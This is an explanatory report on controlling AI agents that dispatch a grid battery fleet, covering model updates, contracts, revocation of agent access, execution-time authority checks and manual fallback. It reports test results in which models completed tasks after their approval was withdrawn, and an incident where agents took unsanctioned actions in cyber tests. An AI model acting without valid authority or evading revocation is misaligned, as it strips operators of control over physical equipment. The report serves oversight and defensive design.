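Industrial companies carefully control changes to their plants, but a hosted model can change without going through that process. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (September 2026) describes three ways this can happen: a vendor turns on a new feature in a product the company approved two years ago, an employee connects an approved tool to another data source, or a model update alters the recommendations operators see.

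CIP-010, the standard on configuration changes, often wouldn't cover the model update. For each medium- or high-impact system, it requires a baseline record of the operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. A hosted model isn't installed on the owner's server, so the baseline may not change when the developer replaces the model. Ampyx Cyber proposes asking which changes to models, prompts, data sources, permissions and vendor features can alter behaviour, and whether the company tests and approves them.

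The simplest protection is version pinning, in which the agent always requests one exact model version instead of the newest. The owner can then decide when to switch, for as long as the developer keeps the old version running. The developer's safety filters and the software that runs the model may still change, so the owner should also send the same test cases every day and look for changes in the answers.

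Suppose the developer gives 60 days' notice before it retires the pinned version. The service company could use the time like this:

| Days after notice | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | The new version processes recorded inputs from the last 90 days |
| 4 to 17 | It receives live data, but its setpoints go only to a log |
| 18 to 31 | It runs the fleet with a limit of 10 MW per round |
| 32 to 60 | It runs under the normal limits, and the old version remains available |

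One copy of the agent can finish the first step in only 72 hours, because 90 days contain 25,920 rounds and each takes ten seconds. But the recorded charge levels result from the old version's decisions, so they don't show where the new version's choices would have led. The logged setpoints in the second step have the same weakness. The batteries respond to the new version only in the third step, which is why the limit has to be low.

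To go back to the old version, the company has to change the version name in a settings file. The harness should also restore the notes from before the switch, because the new version may have saved notes that the old one would read. After day 60, the company can't go back at all. If a fault appears only in the first heatwave, three months later, the company has to choose between running the new version under tighter limits and using a conventional program.

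The company may also get less than sixty days' notice. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw should fix it at once, and a battery company should not insist on keeping the flawed version until testing is complete. The sensible response to an urgent update is to cut the fleet limit immediately and then start the tests. An owner who keeps an old version too long has the same problem as one with an unpatched controller, because attackers have had time to study its known weaknesses.

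The service company could avoid most of this by running the model on its own computers. It could install an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download), record the version in its baseline and keep it for ten years. However, it would have to buy and maintain the hardware, and the model might be less capable than the best hosted ones.

### When a developer stops a model

A developer can also stop a model without offering a replacement. Ampyx Cyber reports that after the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI paused its most advanced reinforcement learning training while it checked its safeguards. The pause shows that a safety finding can lead a developer to stop work on short notice. Pausing training doesn't by itself take a released model away from customers, but a similar finding about a released model could lead the developer to suspend the service.

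The cause could be more ordinary. The service company might miss a payment, or the developer's automated checks might mistake the agent's work for an attack, since both involve sending commands to industrial equipment. The cloud host could also have an outage that affects several developers at once.

A second developer's model could serve as a backup if its own test record were good enough, but it too would need retesting with each update, and it might run in the same cloud. If a conventional program can do the job, a conventional scheduler on the service company's premises is a better backup. The site owner should assume that the model could become unavailable between two rounds, so the plant must be able to carry on without it.

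### Contract terms

Where the standards don't reach, the owner depends on its contract. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners lists what owners should ask of OT vendors. The middle column of this table applies that advice to the battery agent:

| The agencies' advice | A possible clause | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Get explicit details of AI features and where the models run | The service company names every model, version and host, and adds no AI feature without consent | It may not know where the developer runs the model |
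| Require notice if the AI may give improper advice or take inappropriate action | The owner gets a warning within 24 hours of any fault that could affect a setpoint | Someone has to judge which faults qualify |
| Set a policy on the use and storage of data | No company trains a model on site readings | The owner can rarely check |
| Ask whether the product works on premises or without a constant internet connection | Local limits and protection keep working when every outside link is down | A locally run model may be less capable |
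| Give the operator control over turning AI features on and off | Setpoint commands and alarm summaries have separate switches | The vendor may sell them only as a package |

The clause on unsafe advice needs the most work because every LLM sometimes gives bad advice. A vendor that took the duty literally would either send constant warnings or decide that none were needed. The contract should define a reportable fault, for example as one that could have changed a command or bypassed a limit. An incident the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 would be a good test of the definition. According to Ampyx Cyber, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cyber testing runs. If one of those agents used the same model as the battery agent, the owner would want to know about the incident, even though none of the tests involved a battery.

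The deadline for reporting an incident matters as much as the definition of one. OpenAI's detailed report on its July incident is dated 26 August. A full investigation reasonably takes weeks, but an owner needs a brief early warning so it can lower the agent's limits while the investigation continues.

For cloud services, the agencies also recommend clauses on access controls, incident response, audits and who is responsible for AI security. Morgan Lewis suggests that future CIP rules may call for terms on keeping logs, overseeing subcontractors and disclosing changes. The terms on subcontractors and changes are particularly useful to the owner of site 7, because its only contract is with the service company. That contract can require the service company to get the same promises from the developer, and to have the developer get them from its cloud host.

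In practice, the promises may get weaker from one contract to the next. A company with 20 batteries has little bargaining power over a large model developer, which may offer everyone the same standard terms. Alrich doubts that cloud providers will ever be willing to give grid companies the evidence the current rules call for. The service company could then promise the owner 60 days' notice of a model change when the developer has promised it only 30. If the shorter notice leads to a loss, the owner may have a claim for damages, but that won't prevent a bad setpoint from reaching the inverters.

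An owner should therefore sort the terms by what happens if the vendor breaks them. A broken promise about model versions could affect 1,600 MW, whereas one about training data may only expose some commercial secrets, so the owner should back up the promise about model versions with something the owner controls, such as the limit in the site's own gate.

### Access from other countries

Any of the four companies may be based abroad or have staff there. The agencies warn that a foreign business is subject to its home country's laws and may have to follow government directions that conflict with its customer's interests. They advise owners to find out how AI vendors access their data, especially from offshore. According to Morgan Lewis, the cloud-specific standard planned for the 100 series should also cover data held across jurisdictions, though it had no draft in April 2026.

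Some governments have gone beyond advice. Lithuania's parliament voted in November 2024 to bar companies from countries it considers a security threat, including China, from remotely controlling larger solar, wind and storage installations. The main concern was equipment makers, which can be connected to thousands of devices of the same type. Such a ban is reasonably easy to enforce when the foreign company holds a login, because the installation's owner can revoke it.

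Foreign influence can be less direct when an agent operates the site. Suppose a domestic service company holds the only login to site 7, but its agent uses a model from a foreign developer. The developer cannot connect to the battery, but it can change how the agent chooses the battery's setpoints. A rule that covers only who connects would miss this, but extending it to every foreign influence on a command might make it impossible to follow, since it could then also apply to a weather forecast from another country.

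Keeping the data in a domestic data centre can make it harder for a foreign government to seize, but the company that owns the data centre may still have to obey that government. Running a foreign model on the system owner's own computers is safer, because the developer can't change or withdraw it remotely. The model could still contain a weakness that someone planted during training, which tests on ordinary inputs would be unlikely to find.

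The largest change each company could cause is a better guide to where restrictions matter most. A foreign equipment maker that can load new firmware onto every inverter at once is a greater danger than a foreign developer whose model can move the fleet by 50 MW per round, through gates that the site owners control. An owner who replaces the developer but leaves the equipment maker connected spends money on the smaller danger.

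## Revoking access and returning to operation without the agent

An owner who stops trusting an agent, or whose supplier withdraws the model, has to end the agent's access and run the equipment some other way. Revocation is complete only when no further command from the agent takes effect. A single switch rarely achieves this, because an agent can have accounts, tokens and open connections, as well as commands that the sites have already accepted.

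### Four acts that people call revocation

Suppose the service company decides at 17:02 to cut off the battery agent. "Revoke its access" could mean any of these acts:

| Act | What it stops | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling the identity | New logins and new credentials | Tokens already issued, open connections, sub-agents with their own identities |
| Invalidating credentials | Requests using those credentials, wherever a gate checks for revocation | Gates that check only signature and expiry; commands already accepted |
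| Closing the network path | New commands over that path | Other paths; schedules stored at the sites |
| Cancelling accepted commands | Setpoints waiting at the broker and schedules stored at the sites | New commands, unless the owner has also blocked those |

Disabling the agent's account may have no immediate effect because many gateways check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the service that issued it. This lets them keep working when that service is down, but a token issued at 17:02 that expires after ten minutes still works at 17:11, even if the account has since been disabled. To stop it sooner, the gateway has to check a list of revoked tokens or check the token with the issuer before each command.

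Sub-agents are easy to miss when revoking an agent's access. If the battery agent has asked a diagnostic agent to investigate site 7, the diagnostic agent may have its own account and token. The token service therefore needs to record which credentials were derived from which, so that one command can revoke them all. That record won't include a script that the agent wrote and scheduled to run every night under another account.

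The owner can close a network path only if it knows the path exists. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) covers a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, in which 26% of operational AI deployments could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents weren't sure whether another 26% could. These systems typically combine an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor, and according to SANS no single party documents whether the combination can send commands.

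The order of the acts also matters, because the owner may need the network path to cancel stored schedules. For the battery fleet, a sensible order would be:

1. Tell the gates to refuse the agent's commands.
2. Cancel the waiting setpoints and stored schedules, and start the fallback.
3. Invalidate all credentials, including those of sub-agents, and disable the accounts.
4. Close the agent's path once every site has confirmed the cancellation.

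If an attacker may control the service company's office, each site should first close its connection to that office, then have local staff or a local program cancel the schedules.

### How far the fleet can move after the decision

The agent's credential remains valid for ten minutes after the decision at 17:02, so the agent can still send setpoints at 17:05 and 17:10. With a fleet limit of 50 MW per round, those two rounds can change output by up to 100 MW.

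Stored schedules can have a larger effect. Some owners might let each site store the next hour of setpoints so it can keep operating if its link fails. That hour contains 12 rounds, which together can change the fleet's output by up to 600 MW even if the agent's credential stops working immediately.

The delays can also add up. At 17:10, in its last permitted round, the agent could store a new schedule that runs until 18:10.

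| Situation after the decision at 17:02 | Last setpoint takes effect | Rounds | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The credential works until 17:12; sites store no schedules | 17:10 | 2 | 100 MW |
| The credential stops at once; sites hold an hour of schedules | 18:00 | 12 | 600 MW |
| The credential works until 17:12, and each round stores the next hour | 18:10 | 14 | 700 MW |

These figures assume that the gates apply the fleet limit to every stored setpoint. They are worst cases, and a schedule the agent wrote before anything went wrong may be good. If the company is cutting off the agent because the supplier has withdrawn the model, it could reasonably check the schedule and let it run while the fallback starts. If it suspects an attacker has manipulated the agent, it should cancel everything.

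The longer a site can run on a stored schedule without contact, the longer it can also keep following a revoked agent's plan. One compromise is for each site to carry out the next entry only if it has received a signed "still authorised" message in the past 15 minutes. This reduces the largest change that stored schedules can cause to 150 MW, but a site that loses its link will also drop the schedule after 15 minutes. Alternatively, a conventional program can write the stored schedules, so that they don't depend on the agent's authority.

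### Deadlines for removing a person's access

CIP-004-8 gives companies much more time. NERC sets these deadlines:

| What the company must remove | Deadline | Tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive remote access and unescorted physical access, after a termination | 24 hours | High and medium |
| Access that a transferred person no longer needs | End of the day after the company decides this | High and medium |
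| The ability to use sensitive system information, after a termination | End of the next calendar day | High and medium |
| Individual user accounts, after a termination | 30 days | High |
| Old passwords of shared accounts the person knew | 30 days, or longer in extenuating operating circumstances | High |

(Most of the medium-tier duties apply only where someone can reach the system remotely.)

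The battery agent sends 288 rounds of setpoints in 24 hours. Even under the 50 MW limit, it could take the fleet from full discharge to full charging in 64 rounds, or 5 hours and 20 minutes. It could make that swing more than four times before the deadline.

Strictly, none of these deadlines applies to the agent. They cover individuals, and a connection that starts on a timer probably isn't interactive remote access. The deadlines are also counted from a personnel decision, such as a dismissal, and the agent has no equivalent event.

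The deadlines suit people better than agents. A dismissed engineer is not usually sending commands at the time, and a company that suspects sabotage can act within minutes. NERC notes that removing someone's ability to get access may differ from deleting or disabling all their access rights. A company might therefore take back a hardware key on the first day and delete the account weeks later. That works less well for an agent, because a forgotten copy could still be using the account.

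A better deadline for an agent would be measured in rounds. The company could require that at most one more round take effect after the decision. This would cap the total change at 50 MW, including changes from any stored schedules.

The personnel deadlines still matter for people who know the agent's secrets. Suppose an engineer who set up the agent leaves the company and remembers the password for the agent's shared service account. The control room is medium impact, so the 30-day deadline for changing shared passwords doesn't apply. The company should still change the password on the day she leaves, because anyone with it could impersonate the agent.

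### Checking authority when a command takes effect

Revocation can fail because a system checks an approval early and acts on it later. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes checking authority at the moment a change takes effect. The change needs at least one complete justification, which has five parts. For a setpoint at site 7, they could be:

- **A live grant:** the operator hasn't withdrawn her approval.
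- **Current premises:** the facts behind the approval still hold, such as the version of the limits.
- **Completed dependencies:** any step that had to come first has finished.
- **An exact match:** the command is for the approved site and value.
- **An eligible path:** nobody has cancelled the session or sub-agent sending it.

All five parts must belong to the same approval. Suppose one operator approves a ramp under version 9 of the limits. An engineer then issues version 10, and a second operator approves the ramp under that version but later withdraws her approval. A gate that checks each part separately would find an active approval from the first operator and the current version in the second operator's withdrawn approval. It could pass the command even though no active approval covers the ramp under version 10.

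The check and the change must also be one indivisible step, so that nobody can revoke the approval between them. This is straightforward when one service controls both approvals and equipment. When separate services control them, the approval service issues a short-lived reservation for the exact change, much like the excavator's one-use lease. The equipment's gate uses up the reservation as it makes the change.

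A reservation can remain valid after the approval behind it has ended. If it lasts for time *τ* and each service's clock may be wrong by up to *ε*, the change can occur up to *τ* + 2*ε* after the reservation was issued. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, the maximum is 1.2 seconds. Santos-Grueiro notes that immediate revocation requires reservations that the issuer can cancel, or a step that both services carry out together.

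### What the tests found

None of the tests used industrial equipment, but they show why a message telling the agent to stop isn't enough. In one study, five models carried out 18 office and software tasks, and their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the task, the experiment withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The table counts the runs in which the model completed the task without valid authority and nothing outside the model stopped it:

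| Model | No signal | Model received a notice | Model could query the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some requests. The three stronger models nearly always complied when they received a notice. Letting them check for themselves was much less reliable, because Sonnet and Fable often didn't. A notice can also arrive too late. In 12 of its 15 failures with a notice, Qwen had sent the change before the notice could reach it.

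A separate test compared ways of enforcing revocation outside the model. Rechecking the approval just before a change caught earlier revocations but missed every one that came between the recheck and the change. The reservation design stopped the change in both cases. Checking the approval, issuing the reservation and using it typically took about 50 milliseconds in total, which is negligible for a command sent every five minutes.

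When 16 workers on one desktop shared a single client program, almost no changes finished within a 100-millisecond reservation, even when they had different targets. With a one-second reservation, over 98% finished. The battery company could therefore start with reservations of a second or two, far shorter than its ten-minute credential.

Agents also looked for other permitted actions after a refusal. In 12 coding runs with three of the models, the experimenter secretly withdrew permission to publish to a live system. The gate blocked every attempt, and in 11 runs the model instead published to a test system for which it had separate approval. Its instructions named this alternative, so the behaviour was correct. But an owner who revokes access to site 7 should consider what the agent can still do at the other 19 sites.

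The tests found no unauthorised changes behind the gate, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the scoring program applied the same rule as the gate. The mathematical proofs of the design are stronger evidence, but they assume that the approval services are honest and that nothing can bypass the gate. The tests of separate services withdrew approval only before the service issued a reservation. Revocation while a reservation was active was tested only in simulated clock steps.

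### Queued actions and replayed credentials

Santos-Grueiro also reviewed 17 fixed security flaws in three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it. In one of these five, a product queued an action, the owner tightened the policy, and the action ran anyway, which closely resembles the problem with stored battery schedules. The fix checks the policy when the product delivers the action to the machine that will run it, but the action takes effect later. A gate that checks a battery schedule only when it arrives at the site would likewise miss any policy change made between arrival and execution.

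These flaws don't show how common the problem is, since 13 of the 17 came from one product.

A replay is a second use of a credential or permit that should have worked only once. The reservation design prevents this by giving each reservation a unique number and recording when the gate uses it. This does not revoke unused permits, which someone could still use after the owner decides to revoke access.

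Several other 2026 designs address one or both problems, according to Santos-Grueiro's review. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* proposes a lasting record of authorisation to resist replay. *CONTINUITY* rechecks, when a permit for an exact action is used, whether it is still valid, even if it hasn't expired. *AID-Guard* rejects an action if someone has revoked the original approval before the authorisation step.

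Researchers have not yet settled on a way to compare these designs. Another 2026 paper tested a reimplementation of Santos-Grueiro's gate on the attacks from *CONTINUITY* and reported that about 45% of the reimplementation's changes were invalid, compared with none of *CONTINUITY*'s. Santos-Grueiro replies that the reimplementation used a different policy and final check, and that the attacks covered additional requirements.

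### When cutting access causes harm

Suppose each of the 20 batteries is discharging at 60 MW when the company cuts off the agent. If every site drops to zero at once, the grid loses 1,200 MW, which is 12 times what the agent could have changed in the two rounds its credential still allowed.

The fallback should therefore stay within the same fleet limit as the agent. At 50 MW per round, the batteries would take two hours to reach zero output. Each site would deliver about 60 megawatt-hours in that time, or 19% of its 320 megawatt-hour capacity. A site without that much charge would have to ramp down faster, and others could compensate by ramping down more slowly.

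Revoking access can also interrupt an agent partway through a sequence of commands. An agent at a water works might switch pumps by stopping one and then starting another. If the owner cuts its access between the two commands, neither pump runs. At a large battery, an agent might respond to a hot rack by reducing output from 80 to 40 MW in steps of 8 MW. If its access ends at 64 MW and the site holds its last setpoint, the rack keeps heating up until someone or the battery's own protection acts.

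A plant can't always undo a half-finished sequence the way software often can, because some physical actions, such as releasing a chemical into a tank, are irreversible. Engineers should decide beforehand whether each sequence will finish, reverse or hold if the agent is cut off partway through. They can then put the sequence in the local controller, so that the agent requests "switch pumps" and the controller starts one pump and stops the other. An operator should still be able to stop the sequence in case an attacker started it.

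### Handover to automation, a person or a safe state

CISA and its partners advise owners to ensure that every AI-enabled process can revert to traditional automation or manual operation, and to set thresholds for leaving AI control, such as when the system's output falls below safety or performance requirements. The battery company could leave AI control when the agent misses two rounds in a row or a site's charge falls below its floor. The guidance doesn't cover how to handle an action stopped halfway or a schedule stored at a site.

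**Fixed automation** is usually the best first choice because it can take over without waiting for a person. The standby scheduler should start from the batteries' actual output. If the agent left every site at 48 MW and the scheduler's target is 20 MW for each, the total change is 560 MW, which takes 12 rounds, or an hour, under the fleet limit. The scheduler should also read plant data directly and ignore the agent's notes, which may contain the mistake that led to the revocation.

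A person can't send as many commands as the agent. Sending each of the 20 sites one new setpoint an hour would mean sending one every three minutes. If the operator managed the sites in five groups, she would have 12 minutes for each hourly decision. The company would earn less from changing power prices, but the batteries could keep operating. The agencies also suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration and their own senses. The same skills would help an operator who no longer has the agent's summaries.

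**A safe state** is the last resort when neither automation nor a person can run the process reliably. For a battery, this may mean zero output with cooling and fire protection still on. Zero output is safe for the cells but may not be for a grid that is short of power, which is another reason to reduce output gradually. At a waterworks, stopping every pump could leave customers without water pressure, so the safe state might keep one pump running at a fixed speed.

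### Who may order it

The agencies say operators should control when AI features are on or off, and that everyone involved should know their role. They don't specify who may order a fallback. For the fleet, the company could divide the authority like this:

| Who | What they may order |
|---|---|
| The gate or monitoring software | Tighter limits, or a switch to the scheduler when the agent crosses a preset threshold |
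| The shift operator | A switch to the scheduler or manual operation at any site, without asking a manager |
| The owner of a site | Revocation and fallback at that site |
| An engineer and the shift operator together | The agent's return to service |

Stopping the agent should require less authority than restoring it, because waiting for approval gives the agent time to send more commands. But the operator should choose from prepared fallbacks, so that a quick decision doesn't cut the whole fleet's output to zero.

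A phone call alone should not be enough to restore the agent. In the SANS survey of AI threats, one in five respondents reported social engineering of site personnel using deepfakes, which imitate a real person's voice or appearance. Help Net Security notes that plants often approve after-hours remote access once someone recognises the caller's voice. Someone impersonating a manager could ask the operator to reconnect an agent the company had just cut off, or to disconnect one that was working properly during an evening peak.

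The agent should return with new credentials and without its old stored schedules. The company should also find out what led to the revocation, since restoring the same model with the same notes could repeat the problem.

### Whether people could take over

Many companies don't know how long they could operate by hand. SANS (2026) surveyed 696 practitioners for its annual survey of industrial control security. Only 15% said they could safely sustain their critical processes in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control systems, while 34% said they were partially capable and 40% didn't know (Help Net Security, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, 2026).

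The 15% figure is a poor estimate of how many plants could cope without an AI agent, because the survey question was about losing the central SCADA or distributed control system. A plant that loses only its agent may still have its screens, alarms and conventional automation. But if an attacker has reached the SCADA server through the agent, the owner may have to disconnect both, which is much closer to the situation in the survey question.

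Security leaders were much more confident. All those who answered expected their plants to keep running if an attacker fully compromised the office network. Of these, 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% expected to manage temporarily with manual controls. The leaders were asked a different question, however, and SANS warns that their sample was smaller. Only 14% of them reported routine technical testing. Companies required plant managers and frontline staff to attend 58% of their OT exercises, compared with 83% for office IT security teams.

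SANS reported that 56% of respondents to the 2023 survey had documented and exercised a plan for reduced or manual operation, but having a plan doesn't show that they could sustain such operation. The 2023 question didn't cover whether they could continue for 48 hours, so the two figures don't show that the industry has become less prepared.

Staffing also limits an owner's ability to operate without the agent. In a 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk. Using an agent to reduce the number of operators could make this worse, because the remaining staff would have more equipment to run when the agent stopped.

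*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues that the ability to keep operating through disruption should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. The coalition held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration.

SANS recommends testing these plans at least once a year with the operators who would run manual mode, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). A company with an agent can test more often, because it can switch the agent off without shutting down SCADA. The battery company could switch its agent off for one shift each month, starting on a mild day when the grid has spare power.

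The drill should measure the time from the order to the agent's last setpoint that takes effect at any site. It should include a live sub-agent, a stored schedule and a ramp in progress, since a test on an idle fleet would miss the hardest parts of revocation. Once a year, operators could run a few sites by hand for 48 hours, long enough to include a shift change at night and two evening peaks.
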